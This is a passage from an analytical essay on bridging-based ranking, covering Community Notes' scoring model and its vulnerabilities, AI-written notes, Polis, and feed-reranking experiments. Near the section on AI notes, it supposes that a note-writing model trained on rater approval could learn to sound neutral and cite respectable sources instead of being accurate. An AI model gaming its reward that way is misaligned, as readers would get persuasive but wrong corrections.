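Even if bridging worked as intended, it might hold back conflicts that a society needs to have. In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) argue that polarization is often a by-product of struggles for equality. The American civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked a backlash because they threatened the status of a dominant group. In the less polarized past that many researchers look back on, both main parties generally upheld white rule in the South. In their view, putting solidarity before equality would mean accepting existing inequality.

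They also doubt that warmer feelings between parties are a good measure of democratic health, since people may have good reason to dislike a party that acts undemocratically. They cite research in which reducing polarization did not change anti-democratic attitudes. Stanford's Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which compared ways of reducing division, found that one of them lowered partisan animosity but raised support for partisan violence.

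*Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022), published by Tech Policy Press, makes a related critique of an earlier version of Ovadya's proposal. Clyde warns that a system that optimises too hard for bridging could come to treat disagreement itself as the problem. Climate campaigners, for instance, might have to soften alarming news to keep their reach. Clyde contrasts this with citizens' assemblies, whose members spend days discussing an issue and leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, a process people don't go through when they merely receive posts picked by an algorithm.

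In *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023), Thorburn and Ovadya reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not end it. Mediators call this conflict transformation, in which the sides keep disagreeing but in ways less likely to end in contempt or violence. Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and wants research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict.

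This convincingly defends the goal, but not the use of approval to measure it. A feed ranked by approval across racial lines in Alabama in 1963 would have buried demands for voting rights, however politely people phrased them. A ranking that lowered contempt but not disagreement would have treated those demands far better. It could still reduce a movement's reach, because movements rely on moral and emotional language to build support, as Kreiss and McGregor point out. Clyde's comparison with assemblies is less troubling, because bridging would replace engagement ranking, which involves no deliberation either.

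### Groups that drop out of sight

Ranking by approval can also hide ordinary opinions that only one group holds. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, describe how this happens when a site picks a few comments to highlight. In an example based on theirs, a site with three red users and three blue users has room for three comments and scores each by its approval rate in the group that likes it less.

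| Comment | Red users who approve | Blue users who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | Red 1 | Blue 1 | 1/3 |
| D | Red 2 and Red 3 | None | 0 |
| E | None | Blue 2 and Blue 3 | 0 |

The site highlights A, B and C, which please the same two people three times over. The other four see nothing they approve of.

Revel and colleagues propose using a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If a site with *n* users picks *k* comments, then in every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of some comment in common, at least one member must approve of a comment the site picks. Here *n*/*k* is 2, so the site has to pick D, E and one of the others, and all six users get a comment they like.

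In this tiny example, the total score falls from 1 to 1/3. The researchers show that the loss is usually negligible when opinions fall into a few clusters. In tests with real comments about campus protests, the rule improved representation without worsening the conversation on their other measures.

This rule is the best technical answer to the worry about minorities, but it guarantees little. A whole group counts as represented if just one member is satisfied, and a site that highlights ten comments doesn't have to represent a group with less than a tenth of its users. The rule also assumes that everyone sees the same list, so a platform would have to adapt it for personal feeds.

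*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem more fully by pairing bridging with "balancing", which gives each relevant community a fair share of attention. It also proposes labelling posts with the communities that accept them or divide over them, so that readers could see whether a popular view was shared across communities. But the proposed business model works against balancing, because communities could pay to give more weight to the content they value. A fair share for poorer groups would then depend on the subsidies that the paper also proposes.

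### Agreement and truth

Two sides can agree on something false, or share a prejudice against a third group. Advocates of bridging reply that approval from both sides is still a useful sign of quality. According to leaked documents that Thorburn and Ovadya cite, Facebook found that comments with positive reactions from diverse audiences were much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Diverse approval is therefore a reasonable signal to use alongside accuracy checks, but not a replacement for them.

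Another worry is that people will agree only on statements too vague to mean much. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this with four sets of votes from Polis, scoring each statement by its support in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less. More ambiguous statements scored no higher, and in some cases scored lower. This is reassuring about policy proposals that people have come to vote on. But feeds also contain apolitical posts, such as puppy photos and recipes, so a platform might still need to compare political posts only with one another.

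The more serious problem is that people disagree about many true statements. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 27 percent of notes about scams but only about 7 percent of those about elections or immigration. This caution probably helps both sides trust the published notes. But readers get the least help on the most divisive subjects, and they can't assume that a post without a note is accurate.

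### Who chooses the divide

A bridging system needs a measure of who disagrees with whom. Community Notes places people on a single line that roughly matches left and right in politics. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of the first, which they interpreted as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

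Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that caused the least disagreement along the second divide, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. If the second divide were added to the model, someone would still have to choose between requiring agreement across both divides, which would block even more notes, and requiring it across either one, which would let more through. That choice affects what people read about vaccines and wars.

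Reducing division is also a political aim, and people who never agreed to it may see it as manipulation. Ovadya replies that every ranking is a form of social engineering, and that bridging may be the most neutral option because it offsets people's tendency to attend to threats and outrage. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful because calming a conflict usually helps the side that is satisfied with the status quo.

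His better answer is to let something like a citizens' assembly decide. A representative sample of the people affected would hear from experts and interested groups, and would be free to reject bridging. He doesn't trust companies with the decision because they want profit and political favour, or elected politicians because they could use rankings to stay in power.

This would give a ranking far more legitimacy than it has now. However, Ovadya also wants platforms to make bridging the default without waiting for an assembly, arguing that nobody voted for engagement ranking either. That is a reasonable case for trying bridging, provided the platform publishes which divide it has chosen and lets users switch bridging off.

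## Bridging measured by who approves of an item

Community Notes, the bridging system that outsiders know best, selects which corrections written by X's users appear under a post, rather than ranking a feed. X publishes the code and the ratings behind each decision, so researchers have been able to rerun the system, look for weaknesses and test replacements, which is rarely possible with a feed.

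### From ratings to a score

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits a model that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is the general level of all ratings, and a rater's intercept measures how generously that person rates. The two factors represent viewpoint. Raters who approve of the same notes end up with similar factors, even though the system has no data on their political leanings. In practice, left-leaning raters get negative values and right-leaning raters get positive ones, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

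When a rater and a note have factors with the same sign, the last term is positive, and the model attributes part of the approval to shared views. The note intercept, which captures the remaining approval, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose the global mean is 0.2 and every rater intercept is 0. Ninety raters have a factor of +1 and ten have a factor of −1. Two notes compete:

| | Note A | Note B |
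|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Note factor | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from the 90 raters at +1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Predicted rating from the 10 raters at −1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Note B, which the majority loves and the minority rejects completely, has the higher simple average. A rule that shows notes with an intercept of at least 0.40 displays only note A. If the two camps were the same size, the averages would be 0.65 for note A and 0.45 for note B, and subtracting the global mean of 0.2 from each gives the two intercepts. In this example, a note's intercept is therefore how far its average would be above the global mean if the camps were the same size.

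Engineers call the method matrix factorization. It became famous through a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, where the factors helped match films to a person's taste. Community Notes uses the same kind of factors to remove the effect of raters' tastes from a note's score. *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, first described this use and takes its title from the feature's original name.

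### Why a good note can fail

The system doesn't know any of these numbers in advance. It looks for the set that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The second and third parts penalize large values, and the global mean counts as an intercept. Laprevotte (2026) points out in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on factors. So if shared views could explain the support for a note, the model tends to attribute that support to them rather than to helpfulness.

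The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

note intercept = average leftover approval × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Leftover approval is what remains of a rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's generosity and the match in viewpoint. A note with an average leftover approval of 0.5 scores only 0.26 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 at the 36th. Scoring notes lower when they have few ratings is a sensible precaution, because the first few raters may not be typical.

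However, it can also cause a "helpful" rating to lower a note's score. Suppose the note with 36 ratings has just reached the 0.40 threshold, and a generous rater who shares its viewpoint also marks it helpful. The model predicted that approval, so the leftover may be only 0.2, and the score drops to just under 0.40. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, shows that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can raise the score.

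### The current rules for showing a note

Selvam et al. and Laprevotte both give 0.40 as the intercept threshold. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B in the example has a factor of 0.45, so it would pass this second test and fail only on its intercept.

X has added other conditions over the years. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes more. Once it passes, the system holds it back for roughly 30 to 60 minutes to collect more ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after it is written, then becomes permanent.

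Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the original model has evaluated them, so a note no longer has to meet the 0.40 threshold to be published. When Laprevotte rebuilt the original model, only 59.2 percent of the notes X had recently published passed both its intercept test and its factor test. Part of that shortfall arose because the reconstruction matched X's model only moderately well.

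### Effects on sharing

Visible notes slow the spread of misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. In another, by Chuai and others, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The notes are also usually right, at least on medicine. In one study, 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

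But notes tend to arrive late. Laprevotte cites research suggesting that a post has already had roughly 80 percent of its engagement by the time its note becomes visible. If 80 percent of a post's reposts would come before the note anyway, cutting the rest by 46 percent prevents only about 9 percent of the total. Most misleading posts never get a visible note, which further reduces the overall effect. A study of the feature's staggered launch found only a limited fall in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

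Notes were delayed by an average of 26 hours, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The delay can be longer when speed matters most. In a sample of widely seen false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10 percent received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

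### Too few ratings

By January 2025, contributors had proposed 1.85 million notes. X was showing 7.9 percent of them and had marked 4.0 percent as not helpful. The other 88.1 percent still needed more ratings, even though nearly 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful". The share shown peaked at 13.1 percent in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2 percent by May 2025. X published 10.7 percent of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

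Showing one note in ten can be reasonable, since some notes are poor and several may compete for the same post. However, Truong and colleagues cite a study which found that 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. They also report that the share of new authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent by late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them, so a strict threshold can gradually reduce the supply of notes.

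Many notes stay undecided because they get too little attention. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings needed in practice for publication. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every condition of the original model except the intercept. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no ratings from established contributors after the first day, probably because people had stopped looking at the posts they were attached to.

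Simulations by Truong and colleagues also support this. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones unpublished. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it left more than 40 percent unpublished, even with entirely honest raters. The two simulations also differed in other ways, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

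The same simulations suggest that when notes are highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those published could be unhelpful. This is hard to reconcile with ratings on X. When the system asks randomly chosen contributors to rate published notes, about 91 percent of their ratings are "helpful". The algorithm's main weakness is that it leaves out good notes, and there is much less evidence that it shows bad ones.

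Laprevotte proposes to publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already shown. The note must match or beat all five on each of eight measures, including the support, the opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of about 857,000 notes, the rule added some 36,000 that X had not published. Randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published (86 versus 87 percent).

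The rule would do less to reduce delay. For notes that both systems published, it was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, although the average gain was 9.3 hours because X is extremely slow to publish some notes.

### Notes written by AI

X has mostly tried to increase the supply of notes instead of lowering the standard for approving them. Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, while human contributors still do all the rating. A year later, the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86 percent.

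Most of the AI notes come from X's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown, but used only 22 percent of contributors' ratings. It saves ratings by skipping posts unlikely to attract enough of them and by deleting its own notes when the first few ratings look bad. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60 percent of the time. Among posts with a visible note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones, so the program has not simply replaced human writers.

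These figures come from the team that runs the program. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a separate AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, and they used about 108,000 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

On average, raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, as Li and Bakker say, but the difference was almost nothing on the right. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

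X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13 percent against 18 percent of the human ones. The AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually appeared after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, so the disadvantage of appearing late had outweighed their advantage in quality.

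X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful before, and rater approval also decides whether its notes appear. This is risky because a model can learn to sound neutral and cite respectable sources more easily than it can learn to be right, and raters may not open the links. However, X runs automatic checks that compare a note's sources with the post, and nobody has shown that AI notes are less accurate. An accuracy check that does not depend on raters would be the best way to find out whether they are.

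X's quotas may also encourage developers of AI writers to choose easy subjects. An AI writer with a 10 percent success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20 percent success rate can submit 500. The rate subtracts notes marked unhelpful from notes shown. As Andreou and Sirivianos found, X publishes notes about scams far more often than notes about elections, so a developer who wants a large quota has good reason to avoid elections.

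### Raters who work together

Under bridging, a thousand accounts that share one viewpoint can't force a note through, because the model attributes their support to that viewpoint. Blocking a note is easier, since a few extra ratings against it may pull it below the threshold.

Some people try to change a note's status by organizing votes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post by Shadow of Ezra, who also runs a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The note reached "helpful" status about three hours after contributors proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked subscribers to vote it down, and it lost that status after about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, because notes also lose their status without such requests.

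In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, between 5 and 20 percent of raters could suppress the notes they targeted. Raters who did not coordinate could do even more damage. If about 12 percent of all raters consistently voted down every note they thought deserved to appear, the system published no helpful notes. Below that level, a filter that removes unreliable raters worked well, but above it the bad raters shifted the consensus against which the filter judged everyone. Recruiting that large a share of raters would be hard across the whole platform, though perhaps not among the people who rate notes on a single subject or in a small country.

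Promoting a bad note takes more skill, because the support has to look as if it comes from both sides. Selvam and colleagues used past data to show that a small coordinated group could fake this agreement, and that up to about a tenth of the notes with below-average scores could have crossed the threshold this way. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences.

X has expanded those defences. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating histories and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. X widened its checks for suspicious activity in May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025).

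The most promising defence came out of work by Selvam and colleagues. X now computes a second score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and it blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. As with random surveys about single posts, an organised group can't choose whom X asks.

No rule protects equally well against both kinds of attack, because making it easier for good notes to appear also makes it easier for bad ones. In Laprevotte's tests, the new rule cut the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 percent. But five such accounts could promote 17.7 percent of their targets, compared with 4.0 percent under the current system.

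### One line for every disagreement

Each rater and each note gets a single factor, so the model can describe only one division. Selvam and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that with more factors, the system might start to bridge differences in writing style, tone or sense of humour rather than politics. A single factor captures the strongest disagreement, which is usually political.

One drawback is that the line largely misses the second division Andreou and Sirivianos found, over trust in institutions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with separate data on political views in 13 countries. They conclude that even when the line works as intended, the system moderates polarizing posts too little, which creates risks for elections.

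This is hard to fix without giving up the principle that both sides must approve a note. X could lower the approval threshold for notes on election claims, but then one side would see notes it had rejected and would probably trust the other notes less. Professional fact-checkers can deal with such claims without anyone's approval, which is a good argument for keeping them alongside the notes.

Requiring agreement across the political divide has not produced equal results for both parties. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found that contributors had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Earlier research by Allen and others found that contributors target their opponents' posts more than their own side's. But a note needs support from both sides to appear, so biased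 left-wing raters could not easily have produced this gap alone. The gap more likely reflects a difference in how much misleading material each side posts. The result also shows that a platform can't expect bridging to end complaints of political bias.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. It built its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on X's published algorithm. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025, and YouTube has tested one. None is as open as X's. Truong and colleagues used X's code for their simulations because neither Meta nor TikTok lets outsiders see its algorithm or data.

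Meta's notes started slowly. In 2025 it reported about 15,000 notes from 70,000 users and said it had published around 6 percent of them, or roughly 900 notes across three of the world's largest platforms. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 Oversight Board assessment that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in September that Meta was nevertheless starting tests in 16 countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela.

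The American midterms in November were the first nationwide vote since Meta dropped its fact-checkers in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that volunteers wrote notes on politicians' posts but, unlike professionals, did not always check facts. A note that adds background or makes an argument may be useful to readers, but it does not do the job that Meta's fact-checkers did.

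### Polis: agreement between groups

Polis measures approval across groups in a simpler way. Participants in a consultation agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, and the software sorts people who vote alike into groups. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, and it multiplies the estimates together:

score = product, over all groups, of (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

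The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting for too much. A group that has not voted on a statement yet counts as one half. Here is an invented consultation with a group of 80 people and a group of 20:

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scrap the new parking charge" | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% | 0.13 |
| "Make the first hour free" | 52 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.41 |

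The second statement wins even though fewer people support it overall. Because the software multiplies the estimates, strong support in one group can't make up for near-total rejection in another, and a group of 20 counts as much as a group of 80.

Polis has two advantages over Community Notes. It finds new groups, possibly more than two, in each consultation, so two people can be opponents on parking and allies on housing. It also shows statements in random order, so participants don't choose what to vote on, as most Community Notes raters do.

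However, Goldberg and colleagues report that a thorough analysis of one consultation usually takes dozens of hours and some knowledge of statistics. People also have to remove abusive statements and near-duplicates. This much work may be acceptable for a city planning its transport, but a feed has to rank millions of new posts a day.

### Facebook's comments and X's main feed

Facebook has tested ranking the comments under a post by diverse engagement, which is closer to ranking a feed. The system gave each user a vector, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour, so that people who behaved alike had similar vectors. A comment moved up when people with very different vectors reacted well to it. Users then saw fewer bullying comments, and total comment views rose by 0.69 percent.

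The increase is small, but it matters because platforms usually expect better quality to reduce engagement, at least at first. However, Facebook has not made diverse engagement the main basis of its comment ranking. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes choosing the comments a user is most likely to engage with and demoting those that look like spam or abuse.

Learned vectors don't place users on a single line, as Community Notes does, but they have the problem that Selvam and colleagues describe. Two users may be far apart because one follows football and the other follows knitting. A joke that amuses them both then counts as diverse engagement, even if they vote for the same party. This probably does no harm when the aim is to keep bullying out of a comment thread, but it is a much weaker basis for improving relations between political opponents. The test did not measure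 those relations.

X took a first step beyond corrections in June 2025, when it began a trial that highlights posts liked by people who usually disagree, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Highlighting a few posts is much more cautious than ranking everyone's feed this way, and it lets X see which posts win such approval before they gain any extra reach.

Ranking a full feed this way would make the shortage of ratings worse. A post gets most of its attention in its first hours, while a note takes about a day to gather approval from both sides. Likes are more common than ratings of notes, but a new post has none, so the system would have to show the post to people from each side before scoring it.

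A platform could shorten the wait by predicting approval, just as it already predicts clicks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the angry political post from the earlier example a 14 percent chance of a like from a typical left-leaning user and a 1 percent chance from a typical right-leaning one. It gives the explainer on a local vote 7 and 6 percent. The angry post has the higher average, at 7.5 percent against 6.5. But if the platform ranks each post by the lower of its two predictions, the explainer ranks higher, at 6 percent against 1.

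Such predictions would be least reliable for new topics and for accounts with no history. A language model that reads the post itself would not need data on who had liked similar posts.

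## Bridging judged from the text of a post

A language model can score a new post for curiosity or compassion, or for contempt toward opponents, before anyone has reacted to it, and the platform can then move the post up or down. Researchers can test this without a platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders a feed before it appears on the screen. But the score is based only on the words of the post, and a politely worded post may still make readers angrier with each other.

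### Scoring posts for hostility

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adapts eight scales that political scientists use to measure people's attitudes. The scales cover dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for political violence, opposition to working across party lines, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to have friends in the other party, and biased judgments of political facts. The paper rewrites each scale as instructions for rating how strongly a post would promote that attitude in its readers.

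To rate a post for dislike of the other party, a rater checks whether it calls opponents names and whether it is emotional or exaggerated. The post gets 1 point if neither is true, 2 if one is and 3 if both are. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way. They used about half of the posts to refine instructions for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the other 200 to test it. GPT-4's totals differed from the researchers' by an average of 1.2 points, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

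Agreement on single scales varied much more. It was high on dislike of the other party but slightly worse than chance on support for undemocratic practices, which may be partly due to the rating instructions. A post gets 3 points if it supports an undemocratic practice, calls opponents names and exaggerates, and 2 points if it only calls names or exaggerates. There is no rating for a post that calmly recommends ignoring a court ruling. A model can therefore match the human totals fairly well by recognising insults, even if it misses calmly worded support for undemocratic practices.

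In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment that used the human ratings. Most read one of six versions of a mock feed of 60 political posts, while one group saw no feed. They then rated their feelings toward the other party on a 100-point scale.

| Feed | Dislike of the other party, compared with an engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 points |
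| Hostile posts replaced | −4.5 points |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 points (not significant) |
| Chronological | −4.8 points |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 points |

Moving hostile posts to the bottom did no better than a chronological feed, so the result is stronger evidence against engagement ranking than for scoring posts. Reading no political posts had the largest estimated effect. The new rankings did not reduce support for undemocratic practices, one of the attitudes the score was meant to capture. In a second experiment, with 558 people, Jia and colleagues used GPT-4's scores and again found less dislike than with an engagement-ranked feed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

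### Reordering a real feed

Sixty political posts in a row are not much like an ordinary feed. Several of the same researchers therefore moved to X, with an extension for the Chrome and Edge browsers that worked as follows:

1. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts from X and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each one expressed.
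3. The server labelled a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.
4. The server moved those posts and returned the new order to the browser.

This delayed the feed's first load by about three seconds, including for the comparison groups. X's own algorithm still selected nearly all of the posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with this extension in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the paper the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 people who completed the experiment were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. Their feeds were left unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts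 far down the feeds of about half of one group of 727 people. In another group of 529, it gave about half the participants extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone else's feed kept its normal order.

At the start, hostile posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw. Moving these posts down cut exposure to them by 91 percent relative to the comparison group, while adding more raised it by 23 percent. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became 2.48 points colder.

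Both estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with a warming of between 0.15 and 4.06 points. But the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions, and feelings shifted in the expected direction each time, so chance is a less likely explanation. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, although this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

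Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small. But people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent of what they saw, against 0.74 percent in the comparison group, and liked 4.15 percent, against 4.96 percent. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, reposts fell by 38 percent and likes by 16 percent, which a platform would notice.

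The result may be compatible with earlier research done with Meta, which found no effect on polarization, although the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that the two appear to conflict. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects above 0.12 standard deviations. In Jia and colleagues' sample, one standard deviation of feeling toward the other party was about 22 points, so a shift of 2.11 points would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations, too small for the Facebook experiment to rule out. The experiments also changed different things. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist quoted in the same piece, suggests that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable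 effect.

### Looking for curiosity and compassion

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for qualities that a platform might want to reward. The classifiers extend Jigsaw's Perspective service, which many websites use to detect abusive comments. Jigsaw trained a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites. The model gives a comment a separate score for each quality. A comment shows curiosity if its author asks questions or tries to understand a person or idea better. It shows compassion if it expresses concern or support for other people's feelings, and reasoning if it makes specific, well-argued points without disrespect or provocation. Other classifiers detect respect, shared interests and personal stories.

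The classifier scores a comment that shows curiosity higher than one that doesn't about 87 percent of the time. The figure is the same for reasoning and 91 percent for compassion.

The simplest way to rank with these scores is to average the six qualities. A second formula also subtracts points for bad ones:

score = average of bridging qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that sets "us" against "them". Toxicity includes insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. With invented scores, the three posts from the earlier example might come out like this:

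| Post | Bridging qualities | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Bridging score only | With bad qualities subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| A friend's news | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Explainer on a local vote | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The angry post tells a moving personal story and is full of compassion for people on the author's own side, so the first formula ranks it highest. The second formula ranks it lowest because the post also blames and insults the other side.

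### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition organised by Jonathan Stray, tested both formulas in the largest experiment of this kind so far. It received 21 entries, and its judges selected eight finalists. The team had money to test only five rankings, so it chose three from the competition and added the two Jigsaw formulas, with some funding from Jigsaw. One untested finalist would have warned users against scrolling further when it found nothing good to show them.

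Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe what each of the five did:

- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of Jigsaw's six bridging qualities. It added and removed nothing.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the second formula, which subtracts divisive rhetoric and toxicity.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed with posts that OpenAI's GPT-4o model had identified as politically surprising, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans. It also used posts where the person would probably agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse.
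- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each possible replacement. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower of the two scores decided its priority.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high ratings for reliability, up to 15 percent of the feed. A quarter of the weight in the selection went to left-leaning outlets, a quarter to right-leaning ones and half to moderates. The system matched stories to topics each person had seen before.

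The extension covered Facebook, X and Reddit. On X and Reddit, it sent the first 50 posts to the team's server for reordering and left advertisements and posts without text in place. The Jigsaw formulas moved posts by about 30 percent of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. Each platform's engagement ranking still determined which 50 posts the formulas could reorder.

The main sample was 9,386 American adults who kept the extension for at least a week and completed the first survey. The paper reports 2,729 people in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 in each of the other five groups. These figures add up to 9,709 because they include some people who kept the extension but did not complete the first survey.

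The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The team surveyed people when they joined, in the week before the November presidential election, and before the inauguration in January. It then compared how answers changed among people with a new ranking and in the control group. The two Jigsaw rankings started on 6 September, and the other three started in early October, or on 21 October on Facebook. By the last survey, people had had their new feeds for about three to four months.

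### Effects on polarization, time and experience

The main analysis combined all five rankings, as the team had announced in advance. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The measure combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. Asterisks in the table mark results significant at the usual 5 percent level.

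| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
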